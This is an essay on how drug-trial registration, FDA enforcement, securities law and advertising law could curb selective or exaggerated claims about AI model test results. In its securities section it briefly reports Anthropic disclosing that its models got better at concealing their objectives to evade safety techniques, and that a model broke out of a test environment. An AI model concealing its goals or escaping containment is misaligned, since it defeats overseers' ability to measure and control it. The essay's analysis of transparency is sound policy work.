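A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial it intends to rely on, so the FDA's files include trials that were never published in a journal. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical literature for each one. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review, summarises their findings.

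| The FDA's reading | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51 percent of the trials positive, but 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94 percent, appeared positive in the journals. The published results also exaggerated the drugs' real benefit. Patients on the drugs did better than patients on placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data, but by 0.41 in the journals, about a third more.

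Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The 11 negative trials that appeared as positive are harder to blame on journals alone. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* explains how this happens, using a larger set of 105 depression trials. Articles on ten negative trials left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one that had turned out better. Another five articles reported the disappointing main result but said in the abstract, which is all many doctors read, that the treatment worked. The ten could be identified only by comparing the articles with the original plans.

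Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for newer antidepressants. Journals had faithfully reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. That is a big improvement on the 3 of 36 negative trials in the earlier comparison, but a doctor reading the journals would still have missed or misread the results of the other 8.

### How many companies comply

Since 2007, American law has required the people responsible for most trials of drugs and medical devices to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. The legal deadline is 21 days after the first patient enrols, but leading medical journals require registration before enrolment. Results are generally due one year after the trial ends. The reporting rule does not cover the earliest trials, which test a drug's basic safety on a few dozen people.

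DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked more than 4,000 trials whose results were due. Only 41 percent had reported on time. Including late reports, the share was 64 percent, according to InSight+, an Australian medical magazine. DeVito and colleagues found that compliance was not improving and thought this was likely because regulators were not enforcing the law.

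The figures have since improved somewhat. In 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the website. An independent tracker puts the share at 21.5 percent, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*. TranspariMED, which campaigns for the publication of trial results, says the law is badly written, so officials have to search each trial's files to find out whether the law covers it.

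Enforcement has been mild. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA can fine an offender up to $10,000 a day. As of April 2026, the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. TranspariMED reports, on a page updated in November, that the agency has never imposed a fine. On March 30, 2026, the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about some 3,000 trials. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thought it should "just drop the hammer" instead. In October, the FDA sent formal letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

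Europe's regulator has gone further with reminders. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) describes automatic messages before, on and after each due date, and a quarterly report on the share of due results that are missing, now below 10 percent. Bruckner praises the choice of measure. A count of published results would go up every year even if companies hid more of their failures. But nobody seems to check whether the uploaded documents are complete, and an earlier study found some with no basic outcome data.

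An AI lab that promised to publish its test results would probably comply about as well as these companies unless somebody kept a list of what was due. The European reminders suggest that keeping one needn't cost much.

### InterMune's press release

In August 2002 the biotechnology company InterMune received the results of a trial of Actimmune, a drug it hoped would treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. On the main outcome, how long patients lived without their disease getting worse, the drug and the placebo hardly differed (p = 0.5). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug does nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Fewer patients died on Actimmune than on placebo, but this difference also missed the cut-off (p = 0.08). According to the Department of Justice, the trial showed no statistically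 significant benefit on the main outcome or any of the secondary ones.

InterMune then divided the patients by how ill they had been at the start, an analysis it had not planned. Among patients with mild to moderate disease, about 5 percent of those on the drug had died, compared with 16 percent of those on placebo (p = 0.004). In its headline on August 28, the company announced data "Demonstrating Survival Benefit", and in the subheading it said that Actimmune "Reduces Mortality by 70%" in these patients.

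The numbers in InterMune's press release were right. The release also conceded, well below the headline, that the trial had missed its main outcome, although LexBlog (2013) says it omitted this. But a p-value of 0.004 can be taken at face value only if the researchers chose the comparison beforehand, and InterMune chose this one after seeing who had died. Since the drug group was already doing slightly better overall, some subgroup was likely to look impressive.

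Longer follow-up weakened the case for Actimmune. BioWorld reported that 26 of 162 patients on the drug and 36 of 168 on placebo had died, with a p-value of 0.17. InterMune later ran a trial of 826 patients with mild to moderate disease to test the claim properly. It stopped the trial in 2007 because the drug wasn't helping. In the end, 15 percent of patients on the drug and 13 percent on placebo had died. Meanwhile, doctors kept prescribing Actimmune for this unapproved use, at about $50,000 per patient per year.

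In 2009 a jury convicted Scott Harkonen, InterMune's former chief executive, of wire fraud over the release but acquitted him of a separate charge under drug law (Wasserstein, 2009, *InterMune CEO Convicted of Wire Fraud and Acquitted of FDC Act Charge*). According to JD Supra, he received three years' probation and a $20,000 fine, and an appeals court rejected his argument that the First Amendment protected the release. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

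The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA (2013), supported Harkonen's appeal, arguing that the government should not criminalize an interpretation of data that reasonable scientists could debate. The objection is serious because scientists who fear prosecution may stop discussing unexpected findings, some of which are real. But a rule about presentation would avoid most of the problem. If companies had to report the result for the planned main outcome in the first sentence of an announcement, InterMune could still have described the subgroup, and no jury would have needed to decide what Harkonen believed about statistics. A colleague could check an AI launch post against the same rule in a minute, provided the lab had written down its main measure before the test.

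### Promoting a drug before approval

Under 21 CFR 312.7(a), an American company, or anyone acting on its behalf, may not "represent in a promotional context" that an unapproved drug is safe or effective for the use being studied. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the government's online copy, states that the rule isn't meant to restrict "the full exchange of scientific information", including reports of findings in the ordinary press.

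The FDA's oversight of claims about experimental drugs extends to spoken remarks. In September 2021 Nader Pourhassan, then chief executive of CytoDyn, discussed the company's experimental Covid-19 drug in a video interview. The FDA's warning letter, *CytoDyn, Inc* (2022), quotes him as saying survival among critically ill patients was 78 percent after one dose and 82 percent after another. He then imagined it rising to 88 and 95 percent, adding "I am making up numbers". In the full trial of 394 patients, 20.5 percent had died within 28 days on the drug and 21.6 percent on placebo, showing no sign of a benefit on the main outcome. Four months before the interview, the FDA had said publicly that the data did not support the drug.

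In August 2026 the FDA objected to a conference booth display and a brochure in which Alar Pharmaceuticals promoted an experimental form of ketamine as a treatment for depression. The objection was the agency's 21st untitled letter about drug advertising that year, according to Eglovitch (2026), *FDA issues untitled letter to Alar for false advertising of investigational drug*.

Approved drugs come under different rules, but the FDA scrutinizes executives' statements about them just as closely. ImmunityBio sells Anktiva, which the FDA has approved for use with another treatment against one type of bladder cancer. On a podcast in January 2026, the company's executive chairman said Anktiva "actually can treat all cancers". FDA's *ImmunityBio, Inc* (2026) points out that the study behind the approval had 77 patients and no comparison group, and that the company had stopped testing Anktiva alone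 in the same disease because continuing seemed futile. The FDA also complained that ImmunityBio hadn't sent it a copy of the podcast. Companies must file promotional material for approved prescription drugs when they first use it, but they don't usually need permission beforehand.

Both warning letters request a correction as well as deletion. The companies should send it to the people who received the original message, where possible through the same media, and for about as long and as often as the original. An AI lab could adopt this practice without any new law. When the OpenAI vice president deleted his false post about Erdős problems, readers who had already seen it did not learn from the deletion that it was false. A correction from the same account would have reached many of them.

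The ban on promoting drugs before approval would be much harder for AI labs to copy. Frontier models have no approval date on which a ban could end, and a researcher's post on X is often both a scientific report and an advertisement. A ban on describing an unreleased model as capable would also cover warnings about its dangers. Calling a drug dangerous hardly promotes it, but Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview both alerted the public to a danger and impressed potential customers.

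### What companies leave out of a rejection

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the reasons. For decades it kept most of these letters confidential, so investors and doctors had to rely on the company's account. In a 2015 *BMJ* article, Peter Lurie and colleagues, who worked at the FDA and could read the letters, compared 61 of them with the companies' announcements.

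The letters contained 687 statements about problems with the applications, and the companies' press releases included 14 percent of them. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 nothing in the release matched the letter. Seven letters said that more patients had died on the drug than in the comparison group, and only one company mentioned this. Companies disclosed the need for a new trial more often, in 19 of 32 cases, perhaps because investors would eventually notice a delay of several years.

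In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old rejection letters, mostly about drugs it had later approved. It released 89 more that September and said it would publish new ones soon after sending them. A company can still describe a rejection favorably, but readers can now compare its description with the letter.

AI has few equivalents to the FDA's letters. The nearest is an outside evaluator's report. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, but readers did not see the review until November. If a lab and its evaluator agreed beforehand to publish on the same day, readers could compare their accounts before forming an opinion. The FDA removes trade secrets from its letters before publishing them, so confidentiality alone needn't rule out such an agreement.

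### A registered plan for a model test

The devices that limit selective claims about drugs have fairly direct counterparts in AI testing.

| In a drug trial | In a model test |
|---|---|
| Register the trial before enrolling patients | Publish or time-stamp a plan that gives the model version, questions, prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts |
| Name the main outcome | Name the score that will lead the announcement and, in a test for dangerous abilities, the result that would put the model over the threshold |
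| Account for every patient and every trial | Count every run, including failures, crashes and runs of other versions |
| Report within a year, whatever the result | Report by launch day, or by a fixed date if the model stays internal |

Such a plan would have reduced several of the disputes over test scores. Meta would have had to list its 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and say which one it meant to release. OpenAI would have had to say in advance whether o3's main FrontierMath score would be the one with ordinary computing power or the one with much more.

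Researchers have begun to propose registering AI evaluations in advance, and a few have tried it. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a lab to state at least which results could have significantly changed its conclusion about a model's danger. That would answer Mowshowitz's question about what higher number would have put Mythos 5.2 above the weapons threshold. For full credit, the lab must also say whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. The third-party option is sensible because a public plan for testing weapons knowledge could be hazardous.

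*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting on AI tests, applies registration to the people who write the tests. Its checklist includes whether they publicly registered, before building the test, what it would measure and how they would choose or exclude tasks. Test designers can change a ranking by dropping questions after seeing how models answer them, just as labs can by dropping results.

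*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses a strict form of registration. For each part of the study, the researchers put the predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and marking scripts into one file before collecting any data. They keep the file under version control, so anyone can see a later edit, and they leave the original unchanged if they find a mistake. Their software also stops a run if the company's server returns a different model from the one they named. That precaution would have helped people who compared the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview.

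A registration date means little if the researcher could have run the test in private first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering tests for models that haven't been released yet. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, fixed their protocol on March 25, 2026, and set rules for which future models would count. They used the first eligible release, Grok 4.20, for the main test and five later models to check whether the result held. They could not have picked a model because it gave the result they wanted, since they had no access to any of the six when they wrote the rules.

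### Where drug trials and model tests differ

The same solution doesn't work for a lab, because its staff can use the next model months before anyone else. Suppose they privately test it on 20 benchmarks and find five on which it beats a rival. They then register a plan for those five, run them again and publish everything the plan requires. Readers would still be misled, even though the results matched the plan. A drug company could not easily do this, because a late-stage trial needs hundreds or thousands of patients, and doctors and hospitals would know about a secret one. A lab can repeat a benchmark overnight, so it would have to register its plan before the model finished training, or let an outside group supply new questions.

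Speed also makes it impractical to register every test. Engineers test a model constantly while they train it, and most of those runs settle small technical questions of little interest to outsiders. Registration makes more sense for tests that will support a launch claim or a decision about a capability threshold. The lab could count the other runs automatically without registering them, which is easier than in medicine because every run already goes through the lab's computers. The lab could then state in its announcement that a score came from the third of three full runs, or from the best of 40.

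A strict plan would be harmful if it stopped people from reporting surprises. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the lab can tell the software's maker even if it hadn't planned to look for one. Medicine also allows unplanned findings, as long as researchers label them as unplanned and don't treat them as confirmed. InterMune needed about five years to learn that its surprising subgroup result wasn't real, whereas an AI lab that unexpectedly discovers a new ability can often write a plan, test the ability on fresh problems and have an answer within a week. The lab could reasonably ask an executive to wait for that answer before announcing the ability.

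The deadline needs more adjustment. A year is tolerable for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades, but a lab may have replaced its model several times by then. It is also less obvious which results a lab would like to hide. A drug company usually wants its drug to work, but a lab may want its model to succeed at programming and fail at hacking. The deadline should therefore apply to every registered test, because a rule that covered only "negative" results would miss the successes that matter most for safety.

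The greatest difference is that no regulator holds AI labs' complete test results. Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials only because drug companies had submitted them to the FDA, which decides whether a drug may be sold. A lab needs no comparable permission, and if it neither registers nor publishes a test, outsiders have nothing to compare its announcement with. An evaluator working inside a lab, with the access METR had at Anthropic, could fill part of this gap by comparing the lab's log of test runs with its public list of registered tests. The evaluator could then publish the number of unregistered tests, even if the results had to stay secret.

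## Securities rules on company statements and forecasts

No regulator collects AI labs' complete test results, but American securities law lets investors and the government act against a lab that misleads people who buy or sell its shares. The main rule, Rule 10b-5, adopted in 1942, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It also forbids half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they omit a material fact. The rule applies to both private and listed companies, and it covers posts on X as well as formal documents.

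Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been public companies for years, and two more AI developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's xAI in February, raised $75 billion in its June IPO. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares opened 34% above the IPO price, which shows how much investors expected of the company (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Fortune's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had filed before OpenAI, which had still not listed its shares by early December.

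### What an investor has to prove

An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must prove that:

- the defendant said something false or misleading about a material fact
- the defendant knew this or was reckless about it
- the statement was connected with buying or selling securities
- the investor relied on it
- the investor lost money
- the falsehood caused the loss

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. An investor who never saw a misleading post can still sue over it if the shares trade in an efficient market, because courts presume that the price reflects public statements and that the investor relied on the price.

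Suppose a lab's false claim lifts its share price from $100 to $110, and the price returns to $100 when the truth comes out. An investor who bought at $110 and kept the shares lost $10 because of the claim, but one who bought and sold at $110 before the truth came out lost nothing and has no case.

State of mind is often the hardest part of a securities fraud case. The complaint must set out facts that make guilty knowledge at least as likely as any innocent explanation, usually before the claimants can see the company's internal documents. With AI models, those documents include the test results that would show whether the company's statement was false.

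The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, can sue without proving that anyone relied on a statement or lost money. But the OpenAI vice president's false post about Erdős problems would still have made a weak case. He may have misread a colleague's post, and few investors would have valued OpenAI differently because of ten mathematics problems.

### Facts, opinions and praise

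Courts are strictest about statements of fact. A claim such as "The model scored 80 percent" is either true or false, and a true score can still mislead if the lab tested 27 versions and published only the best score.

An opinion is harder to challenge in court than a statement of fact. Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later sued Omnicare over some of those contracts, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued over what it had told investors. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it proves wrong.

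The Court left investors several ways to challenge an opinion. They can argue that the speaker didn't hold it, or that it contains a false fact, as in "we believe our model is safe because outside experts tested it" when no outside expert did. They can also argue that the speaker left out facts about the basis for the opinion, so that investors assumed it was better supported than it was. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. An AI lab would be in a similar position if it said it believed a model was safe but had never tested it for dangerous abilities. The lab wouldn't have to mention every employee who disagreed, since investors know that people form opinions by weighing conflicting evidence.

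Courts usually dismiss legal claims based on vague praise, such as calling a model "transformative", because no reasonable investor would rely on it. Lawyers call this kind of praise puffery. Saying that the model transformed a named customer's business by halving its costs could be risky.

### Forecasts

A forward-looking statement is one about plans, expectations or future performance, as opposed to present fact. In 1995, after companies complained that shareholders sued them whenever a forecast failed, Congress created a safe harbour for such statements, meaning a rule that protects the speaker from liability if set conditions are met. In a private suit, a listed company is not liable for a forecast if either of these is true:

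- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with meaningful cautions about what could make the result different.
- The claimant can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading.

A company can be liable for recklessly misstating a fact, but not for recklessly making a false forecast. Several appeals courts would protect even a speaker who knew the forecast was false, as long as it came with adequate cautions.

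Cautionary statements have to be specific to count as meaningful. Suppose a company predicts that its model will match experts next year. A warning that "AI development is uncertain" would probably not protect that prediction, but it would probably be protected by a warning such as "Our last two models improved less than we predicted, and we don't yet have enough chips to train the next one."

The safe harbour doesn't cover statements of present fact, so it protects only the forecast in "our model scores 80 percent and will match experts next year". It also doesn't apply to cases brought by the SEC or a prosecutor, to companies that aren't yet required to file regular reports, or to initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public.

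SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its pre-listing filing, contains a long warning about the company's forecasts, including a plan to put AI computing satellites into orbit as early as 2028. SpaceX did not claim the safe harbour in the filing, but it could still argue that its warnings kept the forecasts from misleading anyone, an older defence that judges developed.

Investors who buy shares in an offering also have a stronger claim than under Rule 10b-5, because they can sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that anyone knew it was false. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability if they investigated reasonably. This is the nearest thing in securities law to a compulsory accuracy review, because a bank that hasn't checked a statement has no defence if that statement is false.

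| Sentence | Likely legal treatment | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| "It scores 80%" | Present fact, with no safe harbour | The number, the test conditions and any results left out |
| "It will match experts next year" | Forecast, which the safe harbour can protect except in an initial public offering | Whether the speaker believes it and the cautions are specific |
| "It is transformative" | Usually vague praise | Whether nearby sentences give it a factual meaning |
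| "We believe it is safe" | Opinion | What tests the lab ran and what its own safety staff concluded |

A company lawyer has reason to prefer "transformative" to "80%" because an investor is unlikely to win a lawsuit over "transformative", although readers learn much less from it.

In May 2026, the SEC proposed large changes to its rules for share offerings. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, about 74 percent of companies that file regular reports would get simpler registration and more freedom to communicate, up from 36 percent. Husch Blackwell's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Public Company Securities Offerings and Reporting Requirements* adds that more companies could distribute written sales material without a formal prospectus. The changes would not lift the exclusion for initial public offerings, which Congress wrote into the statute.

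Corso (2026), in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*, reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins also suggested protecting companies that fail to report how a highly publicised event affected their business. With that protection, a listed lab might not disclose that a rival's highly publicised new model had hurt its business.

### Checks inside a listed company

A listed company must have disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting information from the staff who know it to the people who write the company's reports. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify these reports every quarter. In 2002, the SEC recommended that companies set up a disclosure committee to decide which facts are material and when to disclose them. The SEC suggested that its members include the chief accountant, a senior lawyer, the head of risk management and the head of investor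 relations.

None of these people would normally know whether a benchmark's answer key was sound. A lab would need to add whoever runs its model tests to the committee, and ask the committee to read launch posts as well as financial reports.

New public companies get time to prepare their internal controls over financial reporting. SpaceX told investors that it had not yet tested these controls and could not rule out a material weakness. Its managers don't have to publish an assessment of them until its second annual report. No securities rule requires an equivalent check on benchmark scores.

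Fair-disclosure rules, in force since 2000, bar listed companies from giving market-moving information to selected investors or analysts first. A company that deliberately shares such information with them must make it public at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish the information promptly, usually within 24 hours. The rules cover senior officials and staff who regularly talk to investors, so a researcher's remark at a conference usually falls outside them.

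Social media posts can satisfy the rules if investors know which accounts to check. In 2012, Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours in a month. The SEC investigated, took no action, and in 2013 said that companies could use such accounts once they had told investors which ones. The rules aim to give everyone the same information at the same time, so a false score would meet that aim if it were published publicly.

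### Publicity around an offering

Companies face tighter limits while they prepare to sell shares. Before a company files a registration statement with the SEC, it generally may not promote the offering. Lawyers call such early promotion "gun-jumping". The company may still publish a bare notice under Rule 135. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced in a two-paragraph notice that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement and had not yet set the price or number of shares.

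After filing publicly, a company can use extra written material, known as a free writing prospectus, but it usually has to file that material with the SEC. SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) consists of screenshots of a website the company had launched for its offering, with case studies and a factsheet. In another filing, SpaceX announced an offer of shares to small investors in Britain.

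Press interviews can cause trouble when a company is about to go public. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO. Google then added the interview to its prospectus, which made the company legally answerable for what the founders had said. AI lab executives would probably prepare more carefully for a podcast if they expected it to appear in a prospectus.

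A lab, like any other company, can keep publishing the kind of factual information it normally gives customers, as long as it isn't aimed at investors. This permission doesn't cover forecasts by a company going public for the first time. A test score in a routine launch post would therefore be much easier to defend than a prediction that next year's model will replace a profession.

The SEC could soon loosen these rules. Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) quotes Atkins saying that companies communicate very differently now than when the SEC last updated the rules, more than 20 years ago.

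### The lawyer who had to approve Musk's posts

The closest precedent for compulsory review of an employee's posts is the SEC's 2018 settlement with Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. On August 7 of that year, Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, and added "Funding secured." The SEC sued him in September, alleging that no investor had made a firm commitment. He settled within days without admitting wrongdoing. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, he stepped down as chairman, and Tesla agreed to supervise his communications and have an experienced securities lawyer review them.

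Musk needed approval before publishing any written statement that could reasonably contain information material to Tesla or its shareholders, but he decided for himself which posts met that description. On February 19, 2019, he wrote without approval that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. The lawyer saw the post and helped him write a correction, which appeared about four hours later. Tesla expected to reach an annual production rate of 500,000 cars by the end of the year, but to deliver only about 400,000 that year. The SEC asked a judge to hold Musk in contempt and said he had not sought approval for any post about Tesla since the policy began.

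In April 2019 the SEC and Elon Musk replaced the general test for which of his statements about Tesla needed pre-approval with a list of subjects, including Tesla's finances, possible mergers, production and delivery numbers, new forecasts, and Musk's own dealings in Tesla shares.

The SEC and Tesla kept arguing about what was covered by the list of topics that needed approval. Letters made public in 2021 showed that the SEC thought Musk had broken the agreement twice more, in July 2019 by posting a target for making solar roofs and in May 2020 by writing that Tesla's share price was too high. Tesla's lawyers replied that neither post had needed approval because the target was only an aspiration and the remark about the share price was a personal opinion.

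Musk asked a court to end the agreement in 2022, arguing that the SEC had pressured him into it and that it restricted his free speech. The judge refused. An appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023, ruling that Musk could not abandon a bargain just because he had changed his mind. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024, and no court is known to have lifted the requirement since.

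A claimant has to prove more than that a statement was false. Shareholders also sued Musk over the 2018 posts and lost in February 2023, even though the judge had told the jury to assume that the posts were untrue.

A lab could use a similar list of subjects, which is easier to apply than the word "material". The list might include test scores, comparisons with rivals, danger thresholds, unreleased models and forecasts. But a securities lawyer may not be the right reviewer for these. Someone who knew Tesla's production plan could have corrected the post about 500,000 cars before it appeared. Tesla's experience also suggests that a reviewer will struggle to restrain an author who runs the company.

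The settlement covers Musk's statements about Tesla, not SpaceX or its Grok models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026) quotes SpaceX's warning that Musk's statements could affect its business or share price, even if they don't directly concern the company. SpaceX disclosed this risk to investors, but the disclosure doesn't require anyone to read Musk's posts before he publishes them.

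### What SpaceX and Anthropic told investors

Musk said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that building AI data centres in space was "a no-brainer" and would be the cheapest option within two to three years. A few months later, SpaceX told investors in its filing that this work was at an early stage, might rely on technologies that don't yet exist, and might never make commercial sense. Cheaper energy on Earth could remove much of the advantage.

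SpaceX was similarly reserved about AI models in its filing. It said the commercial value of frontier models "remains largely unproven" and that nobody knows how long models will keep improving as developers add computing power and data. It also admitted that it might not find or fix every fault in its AI before problems arise. The filing gave investors a less optimistic picture than Musk's public remarks did.

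SpaceX also made it harder for shareholders to sue. Its bylaws send securities claims to a Texas business court, with arbitration as the main fallback, and forbid class actions. Someone who loses $2,000 because of a false claim about Grok would normally join a class action, since a separate case would cost far more than the loss. SpaceX concedes that courts might refuse to enforce some of these terms. If courts do enforce them, small shareholders will have little chance of holding the company liable for an exaggerated claim, and the SEC will have to do most of the enforcement.

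Anthropic's warnings to investors are much more dramatic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that they fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of its people share this concern. Its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or weaken the company's systems. It also warned that a catastrophe might cost more than the insurance industry could pay.

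Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This passage is less dramatic than others, but it may be the most useful for judging capability claims because it gives readers a reason to be cautious about good alignment scores in later system cards.

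Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless thinks the company played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, which is far more informative than the word "could". Mowshowitz also points out the filing's bold claim to investors that Anthropic's core plan depends on AI helping to build better AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

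Anthropic also warned about its leaders' statements, though mainly because they might annoy politicians. Stanciuc quotes its admission that executives' remarks "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". Possible consequences include investigations and worse treatment in government contracts or visa decisions. An accurate remark about danger can cause these problems as easily as an exaggerated one, so managers have a financial reason to discourage both.

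Companies have to be careful about describing something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse people's data when the company already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A lab that writes "our models could escape our controls" faces the same problem if one already has. Anthropic announced that its model had broken out of a test environment in the summer of 2026, so the public knew about it. The wording would carry more legal risk if the incident were still secret.

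### Cases about exaggerated AI

The SEC began bringing cases over exaggerated claims about AI in 2024, when two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had made false statements about their use of it. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice ordering for drive-through restaurants. Presto had said its product eliminated the need for people to take orders, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because Presto cooperated and was short of money.

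The most serious accusation concerns Nate, a private company with a shopping app. In April 2025, prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. According to the indictment, he told them that Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human help, except in unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand.

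The Apple case involves claims closer to those a frontier lab might make. Shareholders sued in June 2025, alleging that the company had misled them about how soon it could add advanced AI to its Siri assistant. Apple had shown off the new features in June 2024 and postponed some of them in March 2025. The shareholders say Apple had no working prototype when it announced the features. If they are right, Apple's prediction also implied something false about the present, and the safe harbour wouldn't protect that implied claim.

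In the cases it brought, the government mostly had to show that people were secretly doing the work or that the AI barely existed. It didn't have to prove subtler exaggerations, such as choosing a benchmark badly or reporting the best of several attempts, which are more typical of frontier labs. No frontier lab is known to have faced an SEC case over a test score. Regulators of consumer advertising, who don't have to show that investors were misled, have brought similar cases.

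### What the rules encourage

Investors can also sue over understatement if a company makes it explicitly. In the Supreme Court case *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had denied three times that it was discussing a merger when it was, and shareholders who had sold too cheaply sued. A listed lab could face the same kind of claim if it told reporters it had nothing stronger than its public model when it did.

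A lab faces much less legal risk if it says nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate Rule 10b-5, and that an omission does so only if it makes another statement misleading. A lawyer reviewing a draft about an internal model can therefore reduce the risk by making a sentence more accurate or by deleting it. Deleting it takes less work because nobody has to find the person who ran the test.

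When a company must say something, its lawyers are likely to add warnings. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of them in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. An investor who read all of Anthropic's warnings would probably still not know which risks most worried the company's researchers. A lab could help investors more by putting its few most likely problems first and saying what evidence it has for each than by adding more warnings.

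These rules also measure importance by what would matter to an investor. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. That document would need its own test of what is material, because people who own no shares would want to know about a 1 percent chance that a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, even though it might barely move a share price.

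## Advertising law and AI safety statutes on false claims

Advertising law protects a lab's customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Since 1972 it has also required advertisers to have adequate evidence for a claim before making it, a requirement known as substantiation. A company that tests a claim only after advertising it has broken this rule, even if the tests support the claim.

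How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim. The FTC considers the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting better evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would want. If an advertisement mentions a level of proof, as in "tests show" or "98 percent accurate", the company must have at least that level. The FTC also holds the company to what a reasonable customer would take the advertisement to imply, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

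In practice, this is a duty to vet. A company can run an advertisement without permission, but someone there has to look at the evidence first.

### Workado's 98 percent

Workado sold AI Content Detector, a tool for determining whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC, the company advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate and said it had developed it using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that its model could classify only academic writing effectively. Independent testing found that the tool was 53 percent accurate on general text. The FTC called this "no better than a coin toss", according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC Over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025).

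If the tool were equally accurate on human and AI writing, an editor who used it to check 100 blog posts that freelancers wrote themselves would wrongly flag about two as AI-written at 98 percent accuracy, and about 47 at 53 percent.

The Federal Register notice (2025) records that Workado promised this accuracy on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. A colleague could have caught the problem by asking which types of text the company had tested.

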